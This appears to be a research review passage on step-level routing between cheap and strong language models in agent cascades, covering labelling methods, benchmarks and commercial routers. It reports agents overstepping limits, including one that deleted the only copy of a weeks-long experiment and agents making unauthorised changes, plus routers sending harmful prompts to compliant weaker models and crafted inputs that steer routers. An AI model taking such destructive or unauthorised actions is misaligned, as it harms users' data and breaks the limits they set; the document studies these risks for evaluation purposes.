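The router's training data came from the full-precision copy's successful runs on ALFWorld. At each step, the two copies' probabilities for the next action were compared. They differed little at most steps and sharply at a few. The router first learned to recognise the 15–20% of steps with the largest differences, then was trained on whole tasks with a penalty for each use of the full-precision copy.

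| Model | Low precision only | Full precision only | Router | Steps at full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 89.6% | 88.8% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.6% | 93.3% | 81.3% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.5% | 69.4% | 59.0% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.0% | 62.7% | 47.8% | 9.8% |

With Qwen3-8B, the router recovered almost all of the full-precision copy's advantage and did better than using that copy on a random 40% of steps (86.2%). With the other three models, it recovered only 20% to 30% of the advantage, partly because it rarely used full precision.

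Both copies of the model use the same vocabulary and tool format, so the history doesn't need translating when one hands off to the other. The developer needs access to the model's weights and enough memory to keep both copies ready. The results measure only the share of steps run at full precision, so they don't account for that memory or for any text the second copy has to reread.

The method is also limited to what the full-precision copy can do, and the two copies are likely to share many mistakes. Disagreement between them is a better signal than the fast model's uncertainty alone because it is closer to the gap between the models in the escalation rule. But if both copies wrongly identify the volume as unused, they will both choose the delete command, and the router will leave it to the lower-precision copy.

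## How step-level routers are labelled and tested

To train or test a router, developers need to know which steps required the stronger model. Most benchmarks don't provide this information because they score only the finished task. If a coding agent takes 30 steps and its patch fails the tests, the result doesn't show which step caused the failure. Identifying that step is known as the credit assignment problem. Hemadri and colleagues avoid it by giving every step of a failed run the same label, and the monitors from Yale and North Carolina were trained on GPT-5.2's assessments of each step.

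### Why quality doesn't split into steps

A weak answer at one step changes what the model reads at every later step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs, most of them with a label for each step. On software tasks, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Hard tasks, where an agent makes many separate mistakes, probably explain part of the increase.

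The value of escalating one step therefore depends on which models handle the others. Testing every combination would determine that value, but a nine-step task with 11 available models has more than two billion combinations.

It takes less compute to record each model working alone and predict the result of a switch from the recordings. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) tested this approach with two small Qwen models on real software issues. Gonuguntla stopped runs 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the files, and let either the same model or the other one continue. Switching models changed 61–94% of the later actions, depending on direction and timing, compared with 16–67% when the same model continued. About three-quarters of the early switches changed the next action.

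Predictions based on the recordings missed all three successes that followed a switch and included two that didn't happen. Five cases are little evidence about success rates, and each model on its own solved at most 3% of tasks. But the recorded actions clearly can't substitute for the actions an agent would take after a switch.

Another option is to train the router to predict where the weak and strong models would act differently, as *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) does. This avoids judging whether a step is correct. Disagreement is easy to observe, but it doesn't show which model is right.

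### Downgrading one step at a time

*TwinRouterBench*, released in May 2026, deals with the credit problem by running the task again after each change. Its developers sorted 11 models into four price tiers and looked for the cheapest adequate tier at each step:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 completes the task. The developers discard failed runs.
2. Starting with the first step, a cheaper tier takes over one step, and the top tier handles everything after it.
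3. The agent runs to the end. The search accepts the cheaper tier if the task still passes with no more steps than before.
4. The search keeps that change and moves to the next step, so later steps receive the cheaper model's actual output.

For a 13-step task, the algorithm needs at most 39 tests of individual tiers, rather than a test of all 67 million combinations of tiers. Opus suggests which tier to try first at each step. As published, the algorithm skips any step that Opus rates as unsuitable for a cheaper model, so some top-tier labels may rest on Opus's rating alone.

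The labels can also be too low. A tier passes if any of its models does, and most tiers have three. If each model had a 40% chance of success from a given step, the tier would pass 78% of the time, but a router that picked one of those models would usually fail. The developers repeated five labelled steps three times each, using a model from the labelled tier, and four of the steps failed once. A manual audit of 64 labels found one mistake, but the reviewers checked only whether labels were too high.

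The static test has 970 steps from 520 tasks. Only about 80 of those tasks have more than one step, and 40 of them are coding tasks. The cheapest tier was enough for 71% of all steps, but half of the 336 coding steps needed the top tier.

In this test, a step passes if the router picks the labelled tier or a higher one, and a run passes only if every step does. The cost saving is relative to using the top tier for every step, and money spent on failed runs reduces it.

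| Router | Steps passed | Runs passed | Coding runs passed | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-KNN | 91.9% | 84.7% | 30 of 40 | 56.2% |
| ClawRouter | 80.8% | 64.6% | 2 of 40 | 53.8% |
| UncommonRoute (rules) | 88.4% | 62.4% | 1 of 40 | 16.0% |
| Top tier throughout | 100% | 100% | 40 of 40 | 0% |

SR-KNN copies the label of the most similar step in the benchmark itself, so its score is an upper bound rather than a fair result. The other two routers follow hand-written rules. The developers also tested Opus 4.6 as the router. It chose the top tier for only 7 of the 147 coding steps that needed it, and all 40 coding runs failed.

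In the live test, routers choose a model for each call while an agent works on 100 software issues, 82 of them from the Django project. The final column adds $0.60 for each unsolved issue.

| Router | Issues solved | API cost | Cost with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UncommonRoute (trained on the labels) | 75 | $25.66 | $40.66 |
| SR-KNN | 75 | $55.61 | $70.61 |
| UncommonRoute (rules) | 73 | $172.56 | $188.76 |
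| Opus 4.6 throughout | 74 | $54.73 | $70.33 |

The trained router is a simple classifier that reads the latest request and a few facts about the conversation. It cost 53% less than Opus and solved about as many issues, which is good evidence that the labels contain useful information about cost. The differences in issues solved are too small to rank the routers.

The rule-based UncommonRoute passed one of 40 coding runs in the static test but solved 73 of 100 live issues. The two tests used different issues, but the static test also fails a run for a single weak step, whereas an agent can often recover from one. A static failure therefore doesn't mean that the agent will fail in live use.

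### Dependence on earlier steps

Paul and Nandy label steps by the quality of each step's own output. They ran 6,250 trajectories with all four of their model tiers and labelled each of about 50,000 steps with the cheapest tier that came within 2% of the best tier's quality. Because steps depend on earlier ones, they labelled each step as if the cheapest adequate tiers had handled all the steps before it, so the router trains on the kind of imperfect context it will receive in use.

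However, these labels account only for what came before a step. A cheap model's summary that scores well but leaves out a fact needed three steps later still counts as adequate. *TwinRouterBench* would detect the omission if it made the task fail.

The router uses five features: the type of step, the estimated depth of reasoning, the number of tool calls, the output format, and how full the context is. Training penalises it for choosing too weak a tier, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall, so a three-tier error is penalised nine times as heavily as a one-tier error. The penalty does not account for the consequences of the step, so the same shortfall is penalised equally whether the step formats a table or deletes one.

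Paul and Nandy tested the router on trajectories it hadn't seen in training. They compared it with other methods, including DAAO, which estimates one difficulty for the whole task, and the router from *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which chooses between two models at each step.

| Method | Quality relative to GPT-4o alone | Cost saved |
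|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, applied at each step | 94.2% | 31.4% |
| DAAO | 98.1% | 36.2% |
| FrugalGPT, applied at each step | 96.8% | 44.1% |
| Budget-aware router | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| AgentRouter | 97.3% | 71.8% |

AgentRouter's quality figure benefits from access to the correct answers, which no deployed system has. When the finished work scored below the quality target against those answers, the system reran the failed steps with GPT-4o. This happened in fewer than 4% of runs, but the router lost only 2.7 points of quality overall, so the reruns could have affected that figure a lot. In production, a language model would have to judge the work instead.

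The method also assumes that the developer knows or can estimate the sequence of steps before the agent starts. An agent that decides to delete a volume only after reading a log doesn't fit that assumption. On an agent framework that the router hadn't seen in training, its accuracy fell by 6–9% and the saving fell to 58%.

### Escalation as a sequence of decisions

A router can also learn from the results of whole runs, without a label for each step. In *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning*, Si, Lee and Bastani (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a small neural network that decides, after each step of a mathematical solution, whether to continue with the small model or escalate. Its inputs are the small model's confidence, the step's length and position, and whether the step gives the final answer. Because the reward depends on the finished solution, the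 network can learn that escalating early is more useful than escalating late.

Si and colleagues minimise cost subject to a limit on lost accuracy:

P(the routed system is right, or the large model is wrong) ≥ 1 − α

With α set at 0.02, the system may fail on at most 2% of the questions that the large model would have answered correctly. The escalation threshold is adjusted automatically during training to meet this target.

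The table compares the policy with STEER, which uses confidence alone, and RSD, which uses a trained verifier. The models are Qwen mathematics models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each cell gives accuracy, then computation per question in trillions of operations.

| | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH500 (competition) | OmniMath (olympiad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 85.2% / 0.97 | 73.0% / 1.82 | 26.4% / 2.72 |
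| Large model alone | 94.6% / 4.42 | 79.6% / 9.10 | 28.2% / 13.56 |
| STEER | 94.4% / 2.66 | 79.6% / 6.38 | 28.3% / 9.16 |
| RSD | 94.4% / 2.27 | 79.8% / 4.56 | 30.0% / 8.54 |
| Learned policy | 94.5% / 2.03 | 82.8% / 5.34 | 29.1% / 8.24 |

The policy did better than STEER on all three sets and about as well as RSD, and it doesn't need a verifier when it runs. It was less successful with GPT-4.1-mini as the large model. On OmniMath, the policy scored 38.6% and GPT-4.1-mini alone scored 43.0%, so on at least 4.4% of questions the system must have been wrong where GPT-4.1-mini alone was right. That is more than twice the target. This may be because the threshold's training rule also accepts a wrong answer if another model approved every step.

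Zhang and colleagues study agents with a strict spending cap per task, where a call to the large model now may leave no money for a later one. They run each task five times with the small model and five times with the large one. If the small model succeeds at least four times, the training example uses it at every step. If only the large model is reliable, they try runs that mix the two at random and keep the cheapest successful one, which may have succeeded partly by luck. If the large model always fails, the router learns to "fail cheaply" with the small one. This is sensible only if a failing run does no harm, and the same is true of TRIM's planner, which also leaves hopeless work to the small model.

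### A harmful run that passes

Suppose a developer uses the *TwinRouterBench* procedure to label the cloud-storage task, with a checker that tests only for free space. In the original run, the stronger model deletes a volume that nobody needs. The search then tries the cheapest tier, the fast model, on that step, and it deletes the volume with the only copy of the customer records. This frees enough space and the run is no longer than the original, so the search labels the step as safe for the fast model. A router trained on that label learns to keep such steps on the fast model.

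The limit on steps can even favour a model that deletes without first checking for a snapshot. A fast model that checked first would take one more step, and the search would reject it. The audit wouldn't help either, because a label at the lowest tier can't go any lower.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar real case. An agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had run for weeks. The benchmark scored the task as solved. Their safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, of which 75% were irreversible. The agent acknowledged the risk in only 3% of them. The count is uncertain because the two models that judged the actions disagreed most on safety.

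Models with similar success rates can also differ in how often they make unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests agents on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, using a program to check every change against what the user authorised. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4. *TwinRouterBench* places DeepSeek V3.2 in its bottom tier and GPT-5.4 in its top tier, yet the two could appear interchangeable on such tasks if labels were based on success alone.

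Part of that difference comes from 45 ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any change counted as a violation. On the other 156 tasks, the violation rates work out to about 13% for DeepSeek and 2% for GPT-5.4. The benchmark doesn't measure severity, so an unwanted comment on a ticket counts the same as a cancelled series of meetings.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found violations in about 27% of GPT-5's successful customer-service runs and in more than three-quarters of Mistral's. Its criteria include how fully the agent answered the user, so not all of these violations were harmful.

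No published study appears to have run a step-level cascade on an agent-safety benchmark. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, come closest. They used recorded runs from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, to study routers that choose one model before the task starts. A perfect choice would have reduced the rate of harm by at most two percentage points, largely because the best model almost never did harm. This result is weak evidence about cascades, because the routers couldn't react to anything the agent did. Bhatti and Vaddina also looked for tests of switching models mid-run under attack and found none.

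### What a suitable test would record

A test of stakes would need to run in a simulated environment where the developer knows what everything is worth. Before each action, the software would save the state of the environment, let each model act from that state several times, and run each version to the end. It would then record:

- what each action changed, and whether the user had authorised it
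- whether the agent or an administrator could restore the old state, and at what cost
- the total loss that followed, including harm at later steps
- whether the router escalated

The escalation rule then gives a score for each decision. Let b be the average loss that the stronger model would have prevented at a step, and c the extra cost of calling it. The penalty is b − c for a missed escalation (b is greater than c but the router doesn't escalate) and c − b for a needless one (b is less than c but the router escalates).

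With the invented prices used earlier, needlessly escalating the log costs about 6 cents, and failing to escalate the deletion costs $19.90. One missed deletion therefore costs as much as about 340 needlessly escalated logs. The live test in *TwinRouterBench* also assigns a cost to failure, but the $0.60 covers only solving the issue another way, and a run that destroyed data while solving its issue would not be penalised.

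A program should record the changes where possible, because models are poor at finding errors in long transcripts. The best of the six models that Rahman and colleagues tested located the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of terminal runs. Searching for dangerous-looking text missed 77% of the unsafe actions. Comparing the environment before and after each action would catch a deleted volume whatever command or script deleted it. *ToolSafe* (2026) also shows that benchmarks can label individual actions, since it marks each proposed tool call as safe or unsafe before it runs. A test of stakes would need a scale of harm instead of those two labels.

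Such a test would take a lot of computation, because the most damaging failures are rare. Developers could include many confusing cases, such as logs with renamed services, and then adjust the results to reflect how often those cases occur in real work. Running two models five times each from every step of a 30-step task would also take 300 continuations. Testing only the actions that change something would take far fewer, but it would miss the value of escalating the step that reads the log.

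## How well routers recognise difficulty and danger

No benchmark yet measures how well step-level routers recognise high-stakes steps, but researchers have tested what influences simpler routers, which read a single prompt and pick one model to answer it.

### Commercial routers against random choice

In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs, a company that builds language models, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They gave each router 800 benchmark queries, 100 from each of eight categories: coding, instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics, question answering, office work, tool use, and Humanity's Last Exam. They recorded which model the router picked, then ran that model themselves so that costs and scores were comparable.

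The baseline for each router is one that picks between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at random, without reading the query. Its cost can be matched to that of any commercial router by changing how often it picks Opus. Gemini is a strong cheap option, since it scored only 1.6 points below Opus and cost 96% less.

Wang and colleagues tested whether routers respond to difficulty by running 26 models on the queries and defining a query's difficulty as the share of models that got it wrong. They then used a measure called gamma to correlate difficulty with the ability of the model the router picked. Gamma is calculated from pairs of queries that differ in both difficulty and the ability of the model picked. It is +1 if the harder query always gets the stronger model, −1 if it always gets the weaker one, and 0 if the two happen equally often. A gamma of +0.20 means the harder query gets the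 stronger model in 60 of every 100 pairs.

| Router and setting | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 queries | Points above or below random choice | Correlation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | 76.1% | $42.95 | −5.5 | +0.08 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | 77.9% | $68.83 | −4.0 | −0.16 |
| OpenRouter auto, extra high | 78.5% | $59.04 | −3.3 | −0.01 |
| OpenRouter auto beta, medium | 73.5% | $9.54 | −7.7 | 0.00 |
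| OpenRouter auto beta, high | 72.5% | $23.50 | −8.8 | −0.07 |
| OpenRouter auto beta, extra high | 79.8% | $56.62 | −2.0 | −0.03 |
| Azure, balanced | 72.8% | $15.69 | −8.4 | +0.10 |
| Azure, quality | 79.3% | $52.09 | −2.2 | +0.18 |
| Not Diamond, cost | 72.5% | $22.91 | −8.8 | +0.07 |
| Not Diamond, quality | 77.2% | $27.41 | −4.1 | −0.12 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 80.9% | $68.97 | −1.0 | +0.15 |
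| Nadir, two tiers | 81.1% | $119.87 | −1.4 | +0.12 |
| Nadir, three tiers | 80.6% | $114.83 | −1.8 | +0.12 |
| OrcaRouter, adaptive | 71.0% | $29.23 | −10.5 | +0.05 |

No router setting beat choosing a model at random. The vLLM router came closest, and its gap could be due to chance, but Wang and colleagues had fitted it on their own training data. OrcaRouter did worst, trailing by 10.5 points, and four other settings trailed by about 8 or 9 points. The random router scored 81.2% for $10 per 1,000 queries, which is more than any commercial setting scored at any price.

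Some of the routers couldn't pick Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came out less than two weeks before the test, so Wang and colleagues also compared each router with a random choice between two models it could have used. Five router settings were within the margin of error of that random choice, and the other nine still did worse.

### What the usual objective rewards

Developers usually judge a router by its accuracy and its total cost. A router built for that objective picks the model i with the highest value of

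q_i − λ × c_i

where q_i is the model's predicted chance of being right, c_i is its predicted cost, and λ sets how much accuracy an extra dollar has to buy. This is the expected-loss rule with the same loss, 1/λ, for every query. Wang and colleagues identify four patterns in the routers' choices and argue that this objective rewards the first three.

The first is difficulty blindness. Escalating the hardest queries does little to improve a router's score on the objective, because the stronger model's advantage is largest at moderate difficulty, as the Rasch formula predicts. Escalating only the queries between the 40th and 60th percentiles of difficulty would give a gamma of 0, and escalating only those between the 60th and 80th would give +0.5. Both choices were efficient on these data, so a low gamma doesn't prove that a router can't distinguish hard queries from easy ones. But a router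 that reliably identified moderately hard queries should beat random choice between the same models, and none clearly did.

Length reversal means using cheaper models for queries with longer answers, although these queries tend to be harder (gamma = +0.52). Suppose escalating a short-answer query costs an extra $0.01 and raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points, while escalating a long-answer query costs an extra $0.10 and raises it by 30. If λ weights cost at 5 per dollar, escalation is worthwhile for the short-answer query (0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05) but not for the long-answer one (0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20).

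Five of the 14 settings showed this pattern clearly. In a test that paired Opus 5 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, escalating the 20% of queries with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy. Escalating the hardest 20% gave only 1.6 points more and cost over 60 times as much.

Wang and colleagues call this "accuracy hacking" and would instead assign every answer its model's average cost. But escalating short answers rather than long ones does save money for a developer who pays by the token. That is the right choice if all errors are equally harmful, but not if errors in long answers do more harm. For an agent, the pattern could help by accident because a delete command is short, but the router would also escalate a command that only lists a directory.

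In semantic matching, the router identifies which kind of benchmark a query comes from and sends nearly all queries of that kind to one model. In most settings, routers showed no detectable tendency to send the harder queries within a benchmark to stronger models. The objective rewards semantic matching because the kind of query predicts both average difficulty and answer length, and is easier to recognise than the difficulty of a single query. Sending each benchmark's queries to a fixed model beat random choice at the two lowest budgets, but the advantage disappeared when every answer was charged at its model's average cost.

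Such a router may do badly on queries that differ from its training data. If the mathematics questions in training are hard, it learns to send even simple sums to the strong model. By the same logic, a router trained on mostly trivial file operations could learn to send every file operation to the fast model, including deletions.

The fourth pattern, a poor roster of models, has a different cause. Not Diamond offers 132 models and OrcaRouter offers 187, 96 of which it used in the test. Nadir's cheaper tiers use Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5, but choosing randomly between two other models gives better accuracy for the same money. Large rosters make sense if mid-priced models fill useful gaps or if models specialise, but Wang and colleagues found little evidence of either. Even with perfect information about difficulty, a router with the best two models came within one point of the best roster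 of any size.

### Avoiding the patterns without beating chance

Wang and colleagues also built a router that avoids all four patterns. It chooses between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5 by predicting difficulty from the internal activations of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, as that model processes the query. Its gamma was between +0.20 and +0.40, depending on the budget, but it scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below random choice. Even a hypothetical router given every query's difficulty did no better than random choice, because the two models are so close in accuracy that routing between them gains little.

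Replacing Gemini with the much weaker gpt-oss-20b leaves more to gain from escalation, but the router with perfect knowledge of difficulty did 6.4 points worse than random choice at $40 per 1,000 queries. It escalated the hardest queries first, which used up the budget because these queries also tend to have the longest answers. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to which queries to escalate, even when saving money is the only goal.

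*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than an oracle that knows which models will get each query right. This gap is larger than the one between R2V Agent's router and its oracle on shell tasks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and one that looks up similar past queries was among the best on every benchmark.

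Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strongest overall, not which will succeed on a particular query. Increasing the training set from 23,000 queries to 302,000, using a larger text encoder and training that encoder for the task added only 1.24 points on average. Wang and colleagues found that ten times as much training data didn't improve their difficulty predictions for new kinds of query. The prompt may not contain enough information to make these predictions.

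### Limits of the commercial study

The commercial study is good evidence that these routers were poor value on these queries, but weaker evidence about agent cascades, because each router chose a model only once, based on a single message. Wang and colleagues left out the routers from Cursor, Factory and Entelligence, which choose a model at each turn of a coding session and are closer to a step-level cascade. The study also counts every wrong answer equally, so it can't show whether a router recognises when a mistake would be more serious.

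The comparison may slightly favour random choice. Wang and colleagues picked Gemini for its strong performance at its price and Opus for its top accuracy, but a developer choosing in advance might not have known either fact. Bhatti and Vaddina measured the benefit of hindsight on a set of harmful requests. Choosing a fixed model with hindsight lowered the harm rate by 0.3 to 3 percentage points when the test requests came from familiar categories, and by 4.5 to 11.3 points when they came from new ones. The benefit is probably nearer the lower end in the commercial study, and it can't explain gaps of 8 or 10 points.

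### A complexity score against a shuffled control

LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* describes a similar test, which the company ran on its own routers. The test used 300 chat, reasoning and code prompts and three Gemini models at different prices. One router uses fixed rules to score each prompt's complexity, based on features such as code and explicit reasoning markers. The control kept the number of prompts each model received but assigned the prompts at random.

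A judge model compared each answer with the most expensive model's answer, with ties counting as half a win. The complexity router won 41.5% of comparisons and the shuffled control won 39.2%. The 2.3-point difference has a 95% interval of −0.2 to +4.8, so it could be chance. On the 100 prompts used to tune the router, its score had an AUROC of 0.524 (0.5 is chance) for predicting when the cheap model would do worse. On chat prompts the AUROC was 0.420, so prompts with higher scores were somewhat less likely to need the expensive model.

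The router identified the type of prompt rather than its difficulty. It sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest model and 97% of code prompts to the middle one. Yet the cheapest model's answer was good enough for only half of the chat prompts, compared with 90% of the reasoning prompts. Used for every prompt, the cheapest model would have won 43.7% of comparisons at about a sixteenth of the router's cost.

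LiteLLM reports that its other router, which matches prompts to examples by meaning, beat the shuffled control by 7.7 points at a similar cost. Much of that advantage probably comes from avoiding the middle model, which did worse than the cheapest one at 14 times the cost. Randomly mixing the cheapest and most expensive models would score about 46.2% at the same cost as the router, compared with the router's 46.8%. As in the commercial study, choosing the right pair of models mattered more than deciding which prompts each one got.

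### Harmful prompts and weaker models

Danger can be much easier to recognise than difficulty, because a request's wording may make it obvious. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested how three versions of RouteLLM and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock handle 50 plainly harmful prompts from AdvBench, a safety benchmark.

| Router | Weaker model → stronger model | Harmful prompts sent to the stronger model |
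|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | Mistral 7B → GPT-4o | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | Mistral 7B → GPT-4o | 8% |
| RouteLLM, Llama 3 8B classifier | Mistral 7B → GPT-4o | 48% |
| Random choice | Mistral 7B → GPT-4o | 50% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | Llama 3 8B → Llama 3 70B | 69.3% |

Four of the five routers sent most of the harmful prompts to the weaker model. RouteLLM's weaker model, Mistral, complied with all the plain harmful prompts, while GPT-4o complied with none. With the matrix-factorisation router, about 48 of the 50 prompts would therefore have got a harmful answer, compared with about 25 under random choice. Kassem and colleagues don't report compliance rates for the Bedrock models, so the routing figures for those models don't show how much harm would have resulted. The matrix-factorisation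 router also sent all of a set of simple arithmetic questions to GPT-4o.

A harmful prompt can look easy because it is often a short request in ordinary words to write something, with no mathematics or code. The right response is a refusal, which takes almost no ability to write. RouteLLM's routers estimate whether people would prefer the stronger model's answer, and this estimate does not account for the harm an answer could do.

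The training votes may have made this worse. RouteLLM learned from about 80,000 Chatbot Arena votes and 120,000 synthetic examples judged by GPT-4. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) found that users penalised models for refusing on ethical grounds, based on nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. If the guarded model refuses a harmful prompt and the weaker one complies, users may vote for the weaker one. A router could then learn that users prefer the weaker model's answers to harmful prompts. This is an inference that neither study tests.

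Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of the 48 harmful prompts sent to Mistral closely resembled examples in the training data, and they suspect the data is the cause. But they also write that the training examples similar to AdvBench mostly favour the stronger model, which would lead a router to send such prompts there instead, so the cause remains unclear.

The result shows that a router can fail to respond to danger even when the prompt states it. There is little reason to expect the same router to do better with "Free up some space", a harmless request that becomes dangerous only once the agent has chosen a volume to delete. With a separate stakes score, like Cloudflare's, a router could at least escalate requests that look easy but contain harmful wording.

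GPT-4o was safer on AdvBench because it refused harmful prompts, so the result doesn't show that a weaker model is more likely to delete the wrong volume. No model should refuse a request to free up space on a storage account. The safer model there is the one that checks for a snapshot, and a model's refusal of harmful prompts is little evidence that it will check. A content filter in front of the router would stop many of the AdvBench prompts and let the storage request through. The models tested are also old, and the choice of model matters less if the fast one refuses reliably.

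Developers can train a router to predict harm instead of quality. Bhatti and Vaddina did this with 393 harmful requests and 44 models. Their predictor used the text alone to estimate whether a model would give a harmful answer. Its AUROC was 0.86 for familiar categories of request but 0.65 for new ones. The router produced less harm on average than the best single model chosen with hindsight when the categories were familiar, but it nearly always sent every request to a single model when they were new.

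Using only the least harmful of the 44 models also has a drawback, because it refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can also craft inputs to influence which model a router chooses. The router therefore shouldn't be the only protection against a harmful action.

### What the trajectory adds

Poor results from single-prompt routers don't show that a step-level router will also fail, because a step-level router can read the trajectory. Lu and colleagues themselves suggest giving routers part of a model's attempt, since it can reveal problems that the prompt doesn't.

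The best direct evidence comes from *SWE-Router*, by Son and colleagues. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model, reading two turns of work raised the routing score on SWE-bench Verified by about 0.15, while reading four turns raised it by about 0.09. With GPT-5 mini as the cheap model, the score rose from 0.549 to about 0.7.

The gain didn't carry over to SWE-smith, a second set of software tasks. Reading the first turns made almost no difference with DeepSeek, and with GPT-5 mini it lowered the score from 0.626 to between 0.482 and 0.547. The router was trained on 400 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues and tested on the other 100, while the SWE-smith tasks came from code repositories absent from its training data. Reading the first turns may therefore help mainly on familiar work, much as Bhatti and Vaddina's harm predictor did best on familiar categories.

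Even on SWE-bench Verified, reading the trajectory didn't help the router predict which of DeepSeek's runs would fail. The AUROC was 0.620 with only the bug report and about 0.60 with one to four turns of work. The routing score may have improved because the router got better at identifying issues where switching models helps, but with only 100 test issues, some of the gain could be luck.

A trajectory should reveal more about stakes than a prompt. In the cloud-storage task, it contains the volume's name, its size and the log by the time the agent proposes the deletion. But Son and colleagues trained their router to predict whether the cheap model would solve the task, and they leave safety to future work. Such a router could receive the whole trajectory and still treat the deletion as a routine step in a run that is going well.

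The trajectory can also mislead a router, since it may include the fast model's misreading of the log and a confident plan based on it. It also leaves out whatever the agent didn't look up, so if the agent never checked for a snapshot, the text won't show that none exists. A program could catch this omission by searching the trajectory for a snapshot query on that volume before releasing a delete command, and holding the command if there was no such query. This search doesn't require any estimate of difficulty, but a router that reads only the prompt can't do it.
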